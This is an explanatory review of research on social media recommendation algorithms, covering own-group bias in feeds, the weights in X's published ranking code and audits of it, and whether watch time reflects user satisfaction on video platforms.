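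If we could rank films by their actual chances, an own-group film would beat a film from another group about 56% of the time, because the large unseen influences would usually outweigh the small bonus. But the algorithm has no data on those influences, so it gives every film with the same visible features the same prediction. This removes most of the variation and leaves the bonus intact, so an own-group film now ranks higher 76% of the time. The same thing happened with Twitter's cropper, where a fixed difference between groups decided more cases as the other differences shrank.

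Averaging also spreads a bias from some users to others. Suppose 80 users out of 100 click on 20% of posts from either group, while the other 20 click on 20% of posts from their own group and 10% of the rest. The average click rate is then 20% for posts from a user's own group and 18% for outsiders' posts. An algorithm that pools all 100 users will rank outsiders' posts lower for everyone, including the 80 users who treated both groups alike. Similarly, if users avoid only some outsiders' posts, perhaps those on one topic, an algorithm that can't identify the topic will rank all outsiders' posts lower.

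Agan and colleagues add that averaging makes a bias easier to detect. In their simulation with 500 clicks, a test on the raw clicks gave an average p-value of 0.12, while a test on the algorithm's predictions gave 0.015. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, so lower values are stronger evidence.) But the predictions have the same average gap as the raw clicks, including any part due to luck, with less scatter around it. If the simulation contained no bias, the test on predictions would still find a significant gap, in one direction or the other, about 70% of the time. A significant result therefore shows that the algorithm treats the groups differently, but not that people do.

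In the second experiment, the rushed men had a slightly smaller own-group bias than the unhurried men, but the algorithm trained on the rushed men's choices had a larger bias than the one trained on the unhurried men's. Hurried choices may have depended less on genre and ratings, which would leave the recommender's group with more influence on the ranking. Alternatively, the algorithm may have learned a chance pattern from its few hundred training users. It would then have acquired a preference that its users did not have even in a hurry. Slowing users down would not prevent this, though the people ranked lower would lose out under either explanation.

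### A double penalty

If people click less on outsiders' posts and an algorithm responds by moving those posts down, fewer people see them, and those who do are still less likely to click. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty. They tested it in a third experiment, in which 757 white men chose films under time pressure. Half saw the films in random order, and the other half saw them in the order produced by the algorithm trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. That algorithm placed own-group films 8.3 places above the others on average, which was about the same effect as belonging to the user's favourite genre had on a film's rank.

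With the random order, men were 0.9 points more likely to choose an own-group film, which was again not significant. With the algorithm's order, the difference was 3.6 points. Own-group films rose from 81% to 85% of those the men saw, and from 82% to 89% of those they chose. However, the researchers told the men in the second group that the list started with the films they would probably like most, so some may have trusted the top of the list for that reason, like the students in the Google experiment. A real feed implies something similar, but the experiment can't separate the effect of telling the men this from the effect of the order.

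### The Facebook audits

Between March and October 2020, the team interviewed 662 American Facebook users over Zoom. Each user shared their screen and scrolled through the first 60 posts, excluding advertisements, in News Feed, the main list of posts from friends and groups. Users scored each post by a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer noted the poster's apparent race without telling the user. The users were mostly young women, with an average age of 27, and about 40% were Asian.

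The scores for the two groups were almost identical. Own-group posts made up the same share of the posts people most wanted to see as of those they least wanted to see, to within a percentage point or two. But when two posts had the same score, the feed placed the one from the user's own racial group 1.19 places higher on average, with a margin of error of about 0.4. That gap is about 70% as large as the 1.69 places associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in how much the user wanted to see a post.

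The shift was only one place in 60 overall, but it was larger near the top of the feed, where it matters most. In *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms*, a dissertation with an earlier version of the study, Davenport (2022) found that own-group posts were up to 25% more likely to reach the top five places than other posts with the same score. The dissertation also measured how well the overall order of the feed matched users' scores, and found a match of 0.11 for own-group posts and 0.07 for the others, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The feed poorly reflected what people said they wanted to see from either group, and it was somewhat worse for posts from outside their own group.

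The researchers compared News Feed with People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested new friends. They expected less bias there because people think harder about adding a friend than about liking a post. In a separate survey of 300 users, responses to all nine questions about deliberation supported this assumption. Of the News Feed participants, 436 also rated how familiar they were with each of their first 60 suggestions. Among equally familiar people, those of the user's own race appeared 0.24 places lower, a difference well within the range of chance. The data rule out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places.

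The team repeated the audit in India with about 200 people, recruited through colleges, and compared Hindus and Muslims instead of races.

| Audit | Own-group advantage in News Feed | Own-group advantage in People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 places (± 0.41) | −0.24 places (± 0.43) |
| United States, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 places (± 0.81) | 0.35 places (± 0.87) |
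| India | 1.11 places (± 0.78) | 0.15 places (± 0.68) |

The News Feed gap appears in all three rows, so it is the study's most secure finding. The contrast between the two systems is less secure. It is clear in the raw American data, but reweighting the sample to match the American population by race, sex, age and education made the estimate for friend suggestions so imprecise that the gap there could be as large as the one for News Feed. The same is nearly true in India. "No detectable gap" is a fair description of the results for friend suggestions, but they don't show that the suggestions were free of bias.

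Agan and colleagues also looked for the double penalty on Facebook. They report that other people of the user's race wrote 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the posts that a smaller group of about 100 users had recently liked or commented on. These percentages don't seem to be comparable, so they may not show a bias that grows at each step. The paper's other data show that people of the user's race wrote 63% of the first ten posts when only posts from people are counted, so the 50.5% figure apparently includes company posts in the total. People of the user's race also wrote 60% of all the posts from people that the audit recorded, which is the same as their share of likes and comments. The film experiment is better evidence of a double penalty.

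### Was haste the cause?

The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides the speed of users' decisions. One ranks posts and the other ranks people, and they presumably use different data. Davenport concedes that the comparison is "obviously not a perfectly controlled experiment" and responds by pointing to the film experiments, in which only haste differed between the two conditions. This is the right kind of answer, but only one of the two film experiments found that haste increased people's bias, which limits how much support they can give.

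The researchers also judged the two rankings by different standards. For posts, they asked what users wanted to see, but for suggested friends they asked only about familiarity. A user may recognise a former colleague without wanting to be friends, so the result for suggested friends, unlike the News Feed result, may not show how well the ranking matched users' wishes.

Closeness may also contribute to the News Feed gap. Facebook may prioritize people the user knows well, who may more often be of the user's own race. The researchers checked this for relatives. Among 120 users who said how they knew each poster, the own-group advantage for posters outside the family was 1.16 places, almost the same as in the full sample. But this check doesn't cover close friends. If people interact most with close friends, and most of those friends share their race, the feed could acquire an own-group bias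 from affection, without any prejudice in how people click.

The audit also depends on users reporting their preferences honestly. People may have given polite scores to posts by friends of other races, which would hide a real preference for their own group and make the feed look more biased than its users. Agan and colleagues have three replies. The participants didn't know that the study was about race, and when the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned it. To hide a bias, participants would have had to keep a running tally of their scores for each group over 60 posts. Politeness should also have affected the scores for suggested friends, but no gap appeared there.

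The first reply is the strongest. The second assumes that polite people would aim for equal averages, but they could simply add a point whenever a post came from someone of another race. The third is weak because people have little reason to be polite about whether a face is familiar. Users also gave their scores to an interviewer who was watching their screen, which encourages politeness. Still, politeness would have had to cancel out the users' real preference almost exactly to produce such similar scores for the two groups. It is simpler to suppose that they wanted to see both groups' posts about equally.

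Users rated dozens of posts in a row, so even their honest ratings were quick judgements rather than endorsed preferences. These ratings showed almost no own-group bias, which suggests that quick judgements can be fair when the question is directly about the post. The researchers did not tell users that the feed ranked their friends' posts partly by race, or ask whether they minded. Most would probably have minded, since they had chosen these people as friends and said they wanted to see their posts.

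### The follow-up experiments

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a public registration with the same title as the paper, describes plans for new film experiments that address the weakest part of the evidence. The participants are again white men, but each experiment has about twice as many as before, and each man chooses five films. On 11 July 2025, the plan was for one experiment with 1,600 people and did not specify the rushed group's time limit. A week later, the researchers planned two experiments of that size, one with a five-minute limit and the other with a one-minute limit, explaining that they did not know how fast people had to go before they felt stressed or acted automatically.

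One minute for five films allows 12 seconds each, which imitates scrolling much better than the original design did. But the researchers calculated that each new experiment could reliably detect an effect of haste only if it was at least 2.1 points, the size found in the first experiment. If the true effect is closer to the combined estimate of 1.1 points, each would probably miss it. The registry showed no results as of March 2026. In May 2026, *Diag Davenport*, the RePEc page listing one of the researchers' publications, still included only the 2023 working paper.

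## Replies, clicks and users' stated values on X

Agan and colleagues had to study Facebook's News Feed without access to the formula that ordered the posts. X, known as Twitter until July 2023, has published much of its ranking code, and two research teams have compared its feed with what users say they want or value.

### How the ranking adds up

X's software scores each post separately for each user. A model predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on the post, and the software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

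score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … − w(not interested) × P(not interested)

Twitter published its ranking weights in April 2023. PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, 10 for opening a conversation and staying at least two minutes, and −74 for negative feedback. The weights multiply predictions of what a user will do, so although the reply weight is 27 times the like weight, one reply doesn't count as much as 27 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the newer code, explains that rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the ranking.

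In January 2026 X released code for a new system that X says uses a model based on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the working weights followed on 13 August. The system predicted about sixty actions. A like still counted 0.5, but a reply now counted 5 and copying a post's link counted 20. If the user and the author followed each other, a reply to an original post counted 20.

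Two made-up posts from accounts a user follows illustrate the effect of these changes. One is pleasant, and the user has a 12% chance of liking it and a 0.5% chance of replying. The other is provocative, and the user has a 2% chance of liking it, a 3% chance of replying and a 0.2% chance of marking it "not interested". The scores below count only these three actions.

| Weights | Pleasant post | Provocative post |
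|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0.128 | 0.267 |
| August 2026 | 0.085 | 0.074 |
| August 2026, user and author follow each other | 0.160 | 0.524 |

The provocative post wins easily under the 2023 weights and narrowly loses under the 2026 weights, unless a friend wrote it. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier also said that the bonus for friends' posts, added in July, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The bonus could reduce ragebait because, in the example, a friend's pleasant post now beats a provocative post from someone who doesn't follow the user back. But a friend's provocative post beats both, and Bier gave no data for his claim.

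The 2026 code also counts the time a user is predicted to spend looking at a post, at 0.004 per second. Ten more predicted seconds therefore add as much to the score as an 8-point rise in the predicted chance of a like. Video platforms rely much more on watch time. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the apparent absence of a viewing-time prediction on Twitter, because people can't help staring at things they would never choose to share.

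X has kept adjusting the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, the X user Mick reports that a like now counts 0.708 and that the penalty for "not interested" has grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. X has also begun labelling posts that fish for replies and, according to its description of the label, predicted replies to such posts don't count towards their ranking. The public code leaves out the final switch, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force. The two audits below cover older versions of the feed, from 2023 and 2024.

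### Two timelines for the same person

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. On average, two to three tweets appeared in both sets. Users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

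The table gives the difference between the algorithm's timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Users' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
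| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The standard deviation here measures how much chronological timelines differed from one user to another. If those differences follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations would make a timeline of average anger angrier than 68% of chronological timelines. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. These differences are clear, but many of the political tweets people would have seen without the algorithm also expressed anger.

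The comparison is good evidence that the algorithm caused the difference, because each user supplied both timelines. Some of the difference may have come from tweets by accounts the user didn't follow, which only the algorithmic timeline could include. The audit can't show which of the algorithm's predictions favoured anger. The readers' lower opinion of the other side was an immediate reaction to single tweets and may not have lasted. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between parties.

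The last two rows of the table show most directly whether people got what they wanted. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline. But users wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological timeline's overall, and they wanted its political tweets less. If more time on the site meant people were getting the political tweets they wanted, the last row should have been positive.

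People gave these stated preferences quickly. As worded in the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues, the question was whether users wanted "to be shown tweets like" the one in front of them, and they could answer yes, no or indifferent. The survey took about half an hour and covered around twenty tweets, with at least ten questions on each, so people had about 90 seconds to read each tweet and answer everything about it. Most of the other questions were about emotions such as anger, which may have made people less willing to say they wanted an angry tweet.

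### A timeline built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each user had judged, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline had less anger, less hostility and weaker political leanings than the algorithm's.

The new timeline had less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. It also had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, had raised opponents' share of political tweets from 11% to 16%, while the share from the user's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. A feed that followed users' stated wishes could therefore show them fewer opposing views than one that followed their clicks.

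On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that users' ratings showed almost no preference for their own racial group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a more deliberate choice than favouring one's own race. This is plausible, since people pick a party partly because they agree with it. If so, users would endorse some of the own-group bias in a political feed, even if other people think it is bad for public debate.

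The researchers could only build the third timeline from about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked. Users may have rejected their opponents' tweets because the available ones were rude. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets rather than at random, hostility fell sharply and users saw no more of their own side than in the original timelines. This suggests that users gave many hostile tweets the same rating as milder ones, so a platform could leave out much of the hostility without going against their ratings.

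### Nineteen values

A person can want to see a tweet without caring much about the values it expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied users' broader principles in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, matching national proportions for ethnicity, gender and party. Each user completed a survey on 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition, achievement and personal freedom. A browser extension collected posts from each user's Following feed, which shows only accounts they follow, and their For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

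The researchers measured which posts X was more likely to promote into a user's For You feed, counting only posts from accounts the user followed. This excluded strangers' posts, which could have affected the result of the earlier audit. X promoted posts that expressed the values of tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature.

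The researchers compared these patterns with users' own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation with users' own values was a moderate 0.30 for the values in posts from followed accounts and −0.15 for the values that X promoted. So people followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X tended to promote the posts that shared them less.

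| Comparison with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X promoted, repeat study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values users thought X promoted | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Values in posts users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The negative correlation was found mostly among Democrats. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in the main study and slightly positive in the repeat. The measure of promotion also pools posts from many users' feeds, so the result shows that X's general pattern of promotion ran against what Democrats valued, but does not show that the algorithm learned what each Democrat disliked.

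Users in both parties thought X promoted their values more than it did. People who haven't noticed what a feed favours have neither accepted nor rejected it. The survey asked what people valued in life, and someone who values caring most may still open X for football and jokes. Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets, which is better evidence of what people want in a feed.

### Do replies explain the mismatch?

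Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Users mostly liked and reposted content that reflected their values, but the posts they replied to hardly reflected those values on average. If people reply to posts they object to and X treats the reply as a sign of interest, it will show them more posts to object to, and they will reply again.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded, but the weights could still give them a large influence. If the predictions matched these frequencies and X still used its 2023 weights, replies would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the score from these three actions, depending on how the rest divided between likes and reposts. With a reply weight of 5, their share would have been between about a quarter and two-fifths.

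There is little direct evidence about replies, and it comes from the 24 hours after users installed the extension, when the researchers recorded 961 actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of those actions, or about 65, split between two parties, so correlations of −0.07 and +0.06 could easily be due to chance. The gap between replies and reposts is wide enough to take more seriously. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper doesn't support this, because likes and reposts were far more common than replies and went to posts that matched users' values.

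All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers did not test whether changing the reply weight, or stopping a group of users from replying, would change those users' feeds. Posts about tradition and security may also share some other feature that attracts engagement. Epstein and colleagues say the proposed loop still needs a causal test.

Their data also point to another explanation for the gap between the parties. The posts that attracted the most likes, reposts and replies from everyone on X expressed values closer to those of Republicans. A model that learns from all users could therefore promote such posts to Democrats even if no Democrat ever replied to one. Bier said the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more such content, which supports the reply explanation. He had access to X's internal data but was defending a change the company had just made. Both explanations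 could be true, and X could find out how much each contributes by changing the reply weight for a random group of users.

### Prestige, emotion and the PRIME theory

In *Algorithm-Mediated Social Learning in Online Social Networks* (2023), Brady, Jackson and colleagues offer a broader theory of what feeds learn from attention. They argue that people naturally attend to and learn from information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional (PRIME). This tendency may once have been useful. For example, copying successful people is often a good way to learn a skill. But a platform that ranks posts by the attention they attract will show far more of this material, and the researchers expect this to cause conflict and mistaken ideas about what other people think.

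The audits support some parts of this theory better than others. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm favoured emotional tweets, especially angry ones. They also count their results as support for the part about morality, but they measured partisanship and hostility, which are only loosely related to morality. The values study's evidence on morality is mixed, because X promoted some moral concerns, such as obeying rules, and demoted others, such as caring for people. The results on in-group content partly contradict the theory, since Twitter's algorithm increased the share of political tweets from opponents more than the share from the user's own side.

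Neither audit tested whether the feed favours prestigious people. The closest result is that X demoted posts expressing self-enhancement, a group of values that includes achievement and power. But that result concerns the content of posts rather than the status of their authors, and an unknown user can also boast about a promotion. A test of status bias would need posts that differed only in the author's apparent rank or popularity, much as Agan and colleagues varied only the recommender's name.

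The published code can't settle the question either. According to JOPR, it includes a rule that can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. The rule gives unknown authors a chance, but the model may still have learned to predict more likes for famous authors.

### Do people value the argument?

People may reply to opponents because they think they should. Someone may answer an intolerant post because they care about tolerance, but the study would record a mismatch between the post's values and the user's. Speaking to 404 Media, Epstein guessed that many people care about engaging across political divides and conceded that the 19 values might not capture this.

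Writing a reply also takes more effort than pressing like, yet in this study replies fitted people's values worse than likes did. If haste were the main source of unendorsed bias, replies should have fitted better. Some replies are surely written in anger, and a person can spend ten minutes on one and regret it later. Still, the result counts against using effort alone to judge how well a signal reflects people's values.

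However, a person can be glad they replied to a post without wanting to see more like it. A user who corrects a false claim about vaccines, for example, would presumably prefer to see fewer such claims. The ranking formula has no separate term for such replies, so a reply adds to the score whether the user enjoyed the post or felt obliged to answer it. The predicted chance that the user will press "not interested" can offset this, but only if users press that button often enough for the model to learn from it.

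Milli and colleagues' survey gives some support to this distinction, since users were less keen on the political tweets the algorithm chose. But the difference was modest, and the survey did not separate tweets users would have argued with from those they would have scrolled past. A minority who enjoy debate could easily go unnoticed in the average.

If that minority exists, removing every disagreement from the feed would be a mistake too. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built by members of Epstein's team, that re-ranks posts by users' stated values. Epstein warns that such feeds could become echo chambers. Asking people soon after they reply to a post whether they wanted more like it would help separate welcome arguments from unwelcome ones. X's code already reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional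 survey.

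## Watch time and dwell time on video platforms

Video platforms rely on viewing time much more than X does. YouTube started using it in 2012, when its engineers concluded that relying on clicks promoted the wrong videos.

### Why YouTube replaced clicks with time

In an article for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building its recommendation system, describes a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon footage. The fan clicks on a video that seems to offer it, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video is the same. The old system counted each of these clicks as a success. According to Business Insider, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor rather than clicks on 15 March 2012.

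Views immediately fell by 20%. In its announcement, YouTube argued that people who watch more are happier with what they find, and that longer viewing brings more opportunities for revenue. The new system also favoured suggestions that lengthened the whole viewing session, not just the time spent on a single video.

Goodrow later conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video earns four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given, and YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers held back from training. YouTube's current help page names long-term satisfaction as a goal, but how long people watch is still one of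 the signals.

Newer platforms had even less reason to count clicks. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that videos in feeds such as TikTok's start playing on their own, so clicks indicate little about satisfaction. But viewing time is available for every video a person sees.

### What a long stay can mean

Someone who spends 40 seconds on a video about a food recall may be enjoying it or worrying about what is in their fridge. They may not have got round to leaving, perhaps because they are putting off something else. Or they may be trying to work out whether the claim is true. In a survey of members of a Chinese developer community, 64% said they often hesitate when a recommendation gives them too little to judge by or when they doubt its quality (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*).

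Video length also distorts the measure. A viewer who loves a 10-second clip and watches it once adds 10 seconds to the log, while one who gives up on a 10-minute lecture after 30 seconds adds 30. Measuring the share watched instead favors short videos, because one full viewing of the clip scores 100% and five minutes of the lecture scores only 50%. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) describes several corrections, including one that compares each viewing time with the usual time for that user and video. These corrections adjust for length, but they can't be used to distinguish watching out of enjoyment from watching out of worry.

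Recommendations respond to watch time. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) used automated viewers that either skipped every video after 3 seconds or stayed longer, up to 60 seconds, on videos about a chosen topic. The second kind received more videos on that topic. Automated viewers have no interests, so the system was responding only to the time they spent.

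### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts only to the current video. If the video appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective one decides. The reflective one also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing that the impulsive one may take over. The model has four quantities:

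- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective side while it still wants to watch.
- *W* is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q*, the span, is the chance after each video that the reflective side still wants another.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive side.

On average, the reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) videos. After that it gains nothing more, but the impulsive side keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average. Call these two numbers A and B. Then:

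videos watched = A + B

net benefit = A(v − W) − B·W

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both totals are zero.

A platform that counts viewing measures only the total, A + B. Each extra video adds 1 to that total, but a wanted video adds v − W to the user's benefit, while an unwanted one subtracts W. More viewing therefore leaves the user worse off whenever the loss from extra unwanted videos exceeds the combined gain from extra wanted videos and any increase in the value of wanted videos.

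Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, and no video appeals to the impulsive side. The user watches five videos and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then tries some changes.

| Feed | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Longer-lasting interest (q = 0.86) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish (p = 0.67) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
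| Still more moreish (p = 0.71) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce the same amount of viewing, but one gives the user seven times the benefit of the other. If the platform can change only moreishness, the last feed maximises viewing but gives the user no benefit. Any further increase makes the user quit, so the platform sees viewing rise steadily and then drop to zero without warning.

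Moreishness isn't always harmful, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better. Suppose v rises with p according to v = 1.5 + 0.8p. At p = 0.5, the user watches six videos and gains 3.5, which is more than at the start. But maximising viewing would push p to about 0.86, where the user watches almost 11 videos and again gains nothing.

Watch time can mislead even when the user's impulsive side plays no part. Raghavan (2022), summarizing the paper, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. If two clear videos worth 3 each answer the question, the user gains 4 after subtracting 1 per video for the user's time. If the platform offers muddled videos worth 1.5 each and the user needs five, the user gains only 2.5 but watches more than twice as many videos.

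Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the problem would remain even without advertising. They also assume that a user's reflective preferences are the true ones, which philosophers dispute. The model shows that viewing time can rise while users become less happy, but measuring how often this happens requires data. Raghavan suggests turning off autoplay and checking which kinds of video lose viewers, since those are likely to be the moreish ones.

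### Limits people set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) examines how much people would cut their social media use if they could bind themselves in advance. The experiment took place in 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube, according to Brookings' *Digital addiction*. According to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), the 1,933 participants went through a series of three-week periods. Some received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during one of these periods. Some could set their own daily limit for each app, which they usually couldn't override on the spot.

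People who received the bonus still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that their use was partly habit. The limits, which also reduced use substantially, are better evidence of what people endorse, because someone content with their own use has little reason to restrict it. Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for almost a third of social media use. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that both treatments brought people's screen time closer to what they had called ideal, and that participants reported losing less sleep.

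This is unusually direct evidence that people reject some of their own behaviour, because participants chose their own limits. But the estimate of "almost a third" depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment measured time on whole apps, so it can't show which videos people would have given up or how much of the excess use came from recommendations.

### Viewing time and regret

Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, compared time with regret more closely. For seven days, 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, answered a short survey after closing a social media app. They rated their regret from 1 to 7 and said whether they had spent more or less time than intended. Their phones recorded the length of each of the 1,445 sessions.

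People tended to regret longer sessions slightly more, but the correlation was 0.20, so length accounted for only about 4% of the variation in regret. Staying longer than intended had a correlation of 0.48 with regret and accounted for about 23% of the variation. In a statistical model that included both, the link between length and regret halved, while the link between overstaying and regret hardly changed. Regret was also higher at night, even among sessions of equal length. YouTube had the highest average regret of the apps, at 3.8, followed by TikTok at 3.6.

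The comparison somewhat favors overshooting over length as a predictor of regret. People reported their regret and their overshooting in the same survey, so someone annoyed with themselves could easily have exaggerated both, while the phone measured length independently. The sample is also small. However, Ahmed and colleagues cite a much larger earlier study by Lukoff and colleagues, covering 86,402 sessions of app use, in which length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. Those feelings depended instead on whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit. A log of viewing times doesn't record why people opened the app or how long they intended to watch.

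### Hesitation and tolerance

In a study presented at CHI 2026, Zou and colleagues examined the time people spend before realising they aren't interested. They call the initial uncertainty *hesitation*, or *tolerance* if it leads to unwanted viewing and ends in disinterest. Their two surveys received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or that their time had been wasted when they spent a long time on something and then found it uninteresting. The finding that 70% would eventually leave a platform that kept doing this to them is less informative, because the question strongly suggests that answer.

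The researchers then tested a change on a Chinese streaming service with tens of millions of users. Its recommender had counted every click on a video as a sign of interest. In the new version, a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they did on average. The system treated shorter views as rejections in two groups and as weak signs of interest in two others. Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for a week.

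| Group | Shorter views counted as | Users returning the next day | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejection | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Rejection | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak interest | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak interest | +0.58% | −1.77% |

More people came back in all four groups, and in three of them people spent less time. Daily results ranged from −1.8% to +2.7%, so no single group is convincing on its own, but the 28 days together are unlikely to be due to chance. Zou and colleagues suggest that people hadn't wanted to spend the lost minutes. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't ask these users, and they acknowledge that people may also return to an app out of habit.

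Their measure of tolerance is also looser than their definition. It counts anyone who watches less than their usual share of a video, which includes both a person who leaves after two seconds and one who enjoys an hour of a three-hour film. The experiment also still used viewing time in the recommender, replacing raw clicks with clicks weighted by viewing, much as YouTube had done in 2012. The results therefore support using time to judge a video, but count against using total time to judge the platform.

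### Attractive and high-status people

None of these studies tested whether training on viewing time makes a recommender favour attractive or high-status people. In its 2012 announcement, YouTube joked about "cleavage thumbnails", but as an example of what *clicks* had rewarded. Fortune (2019) reported that loyal viewers give glowing survey answers, particularly about stars, which suggests that satisfaction surveys could favour famous people too.

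The closest measurements come from *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, which surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries. For topics such as celebrities and fashion, users' intention to return for similar posts correlated on average at 0.65 with how well videos matched their interests and at 0.51 with whether the videos were worth their time. For topics such as learning and motivation, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.69. Celebrity videos may therefore bring people back without seeming especially worthwhile. But these results concern the topic of a video, not the looks or rank of the person in it.

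### Is time still a fair guide?

Watch time often rises with satisfaction. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked users of a short-video platform whether they were satisfied with the video they were watching. Satisfied users engaged with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied users less. Training the recommender partly on these answers raised satisfaction, and it also raised watch time by about 0.5%. Goodrow reports a similar result from YouTube, where demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months.

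These surveys also have limitations. The platform showed its question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those led to a response, so at most one view in 10,000 produced an answer. The question appeared only after 7 seconds or half the video, so it missed people who skipped the video right away. It also measured satisfaction during the video, not what people thought of it later.

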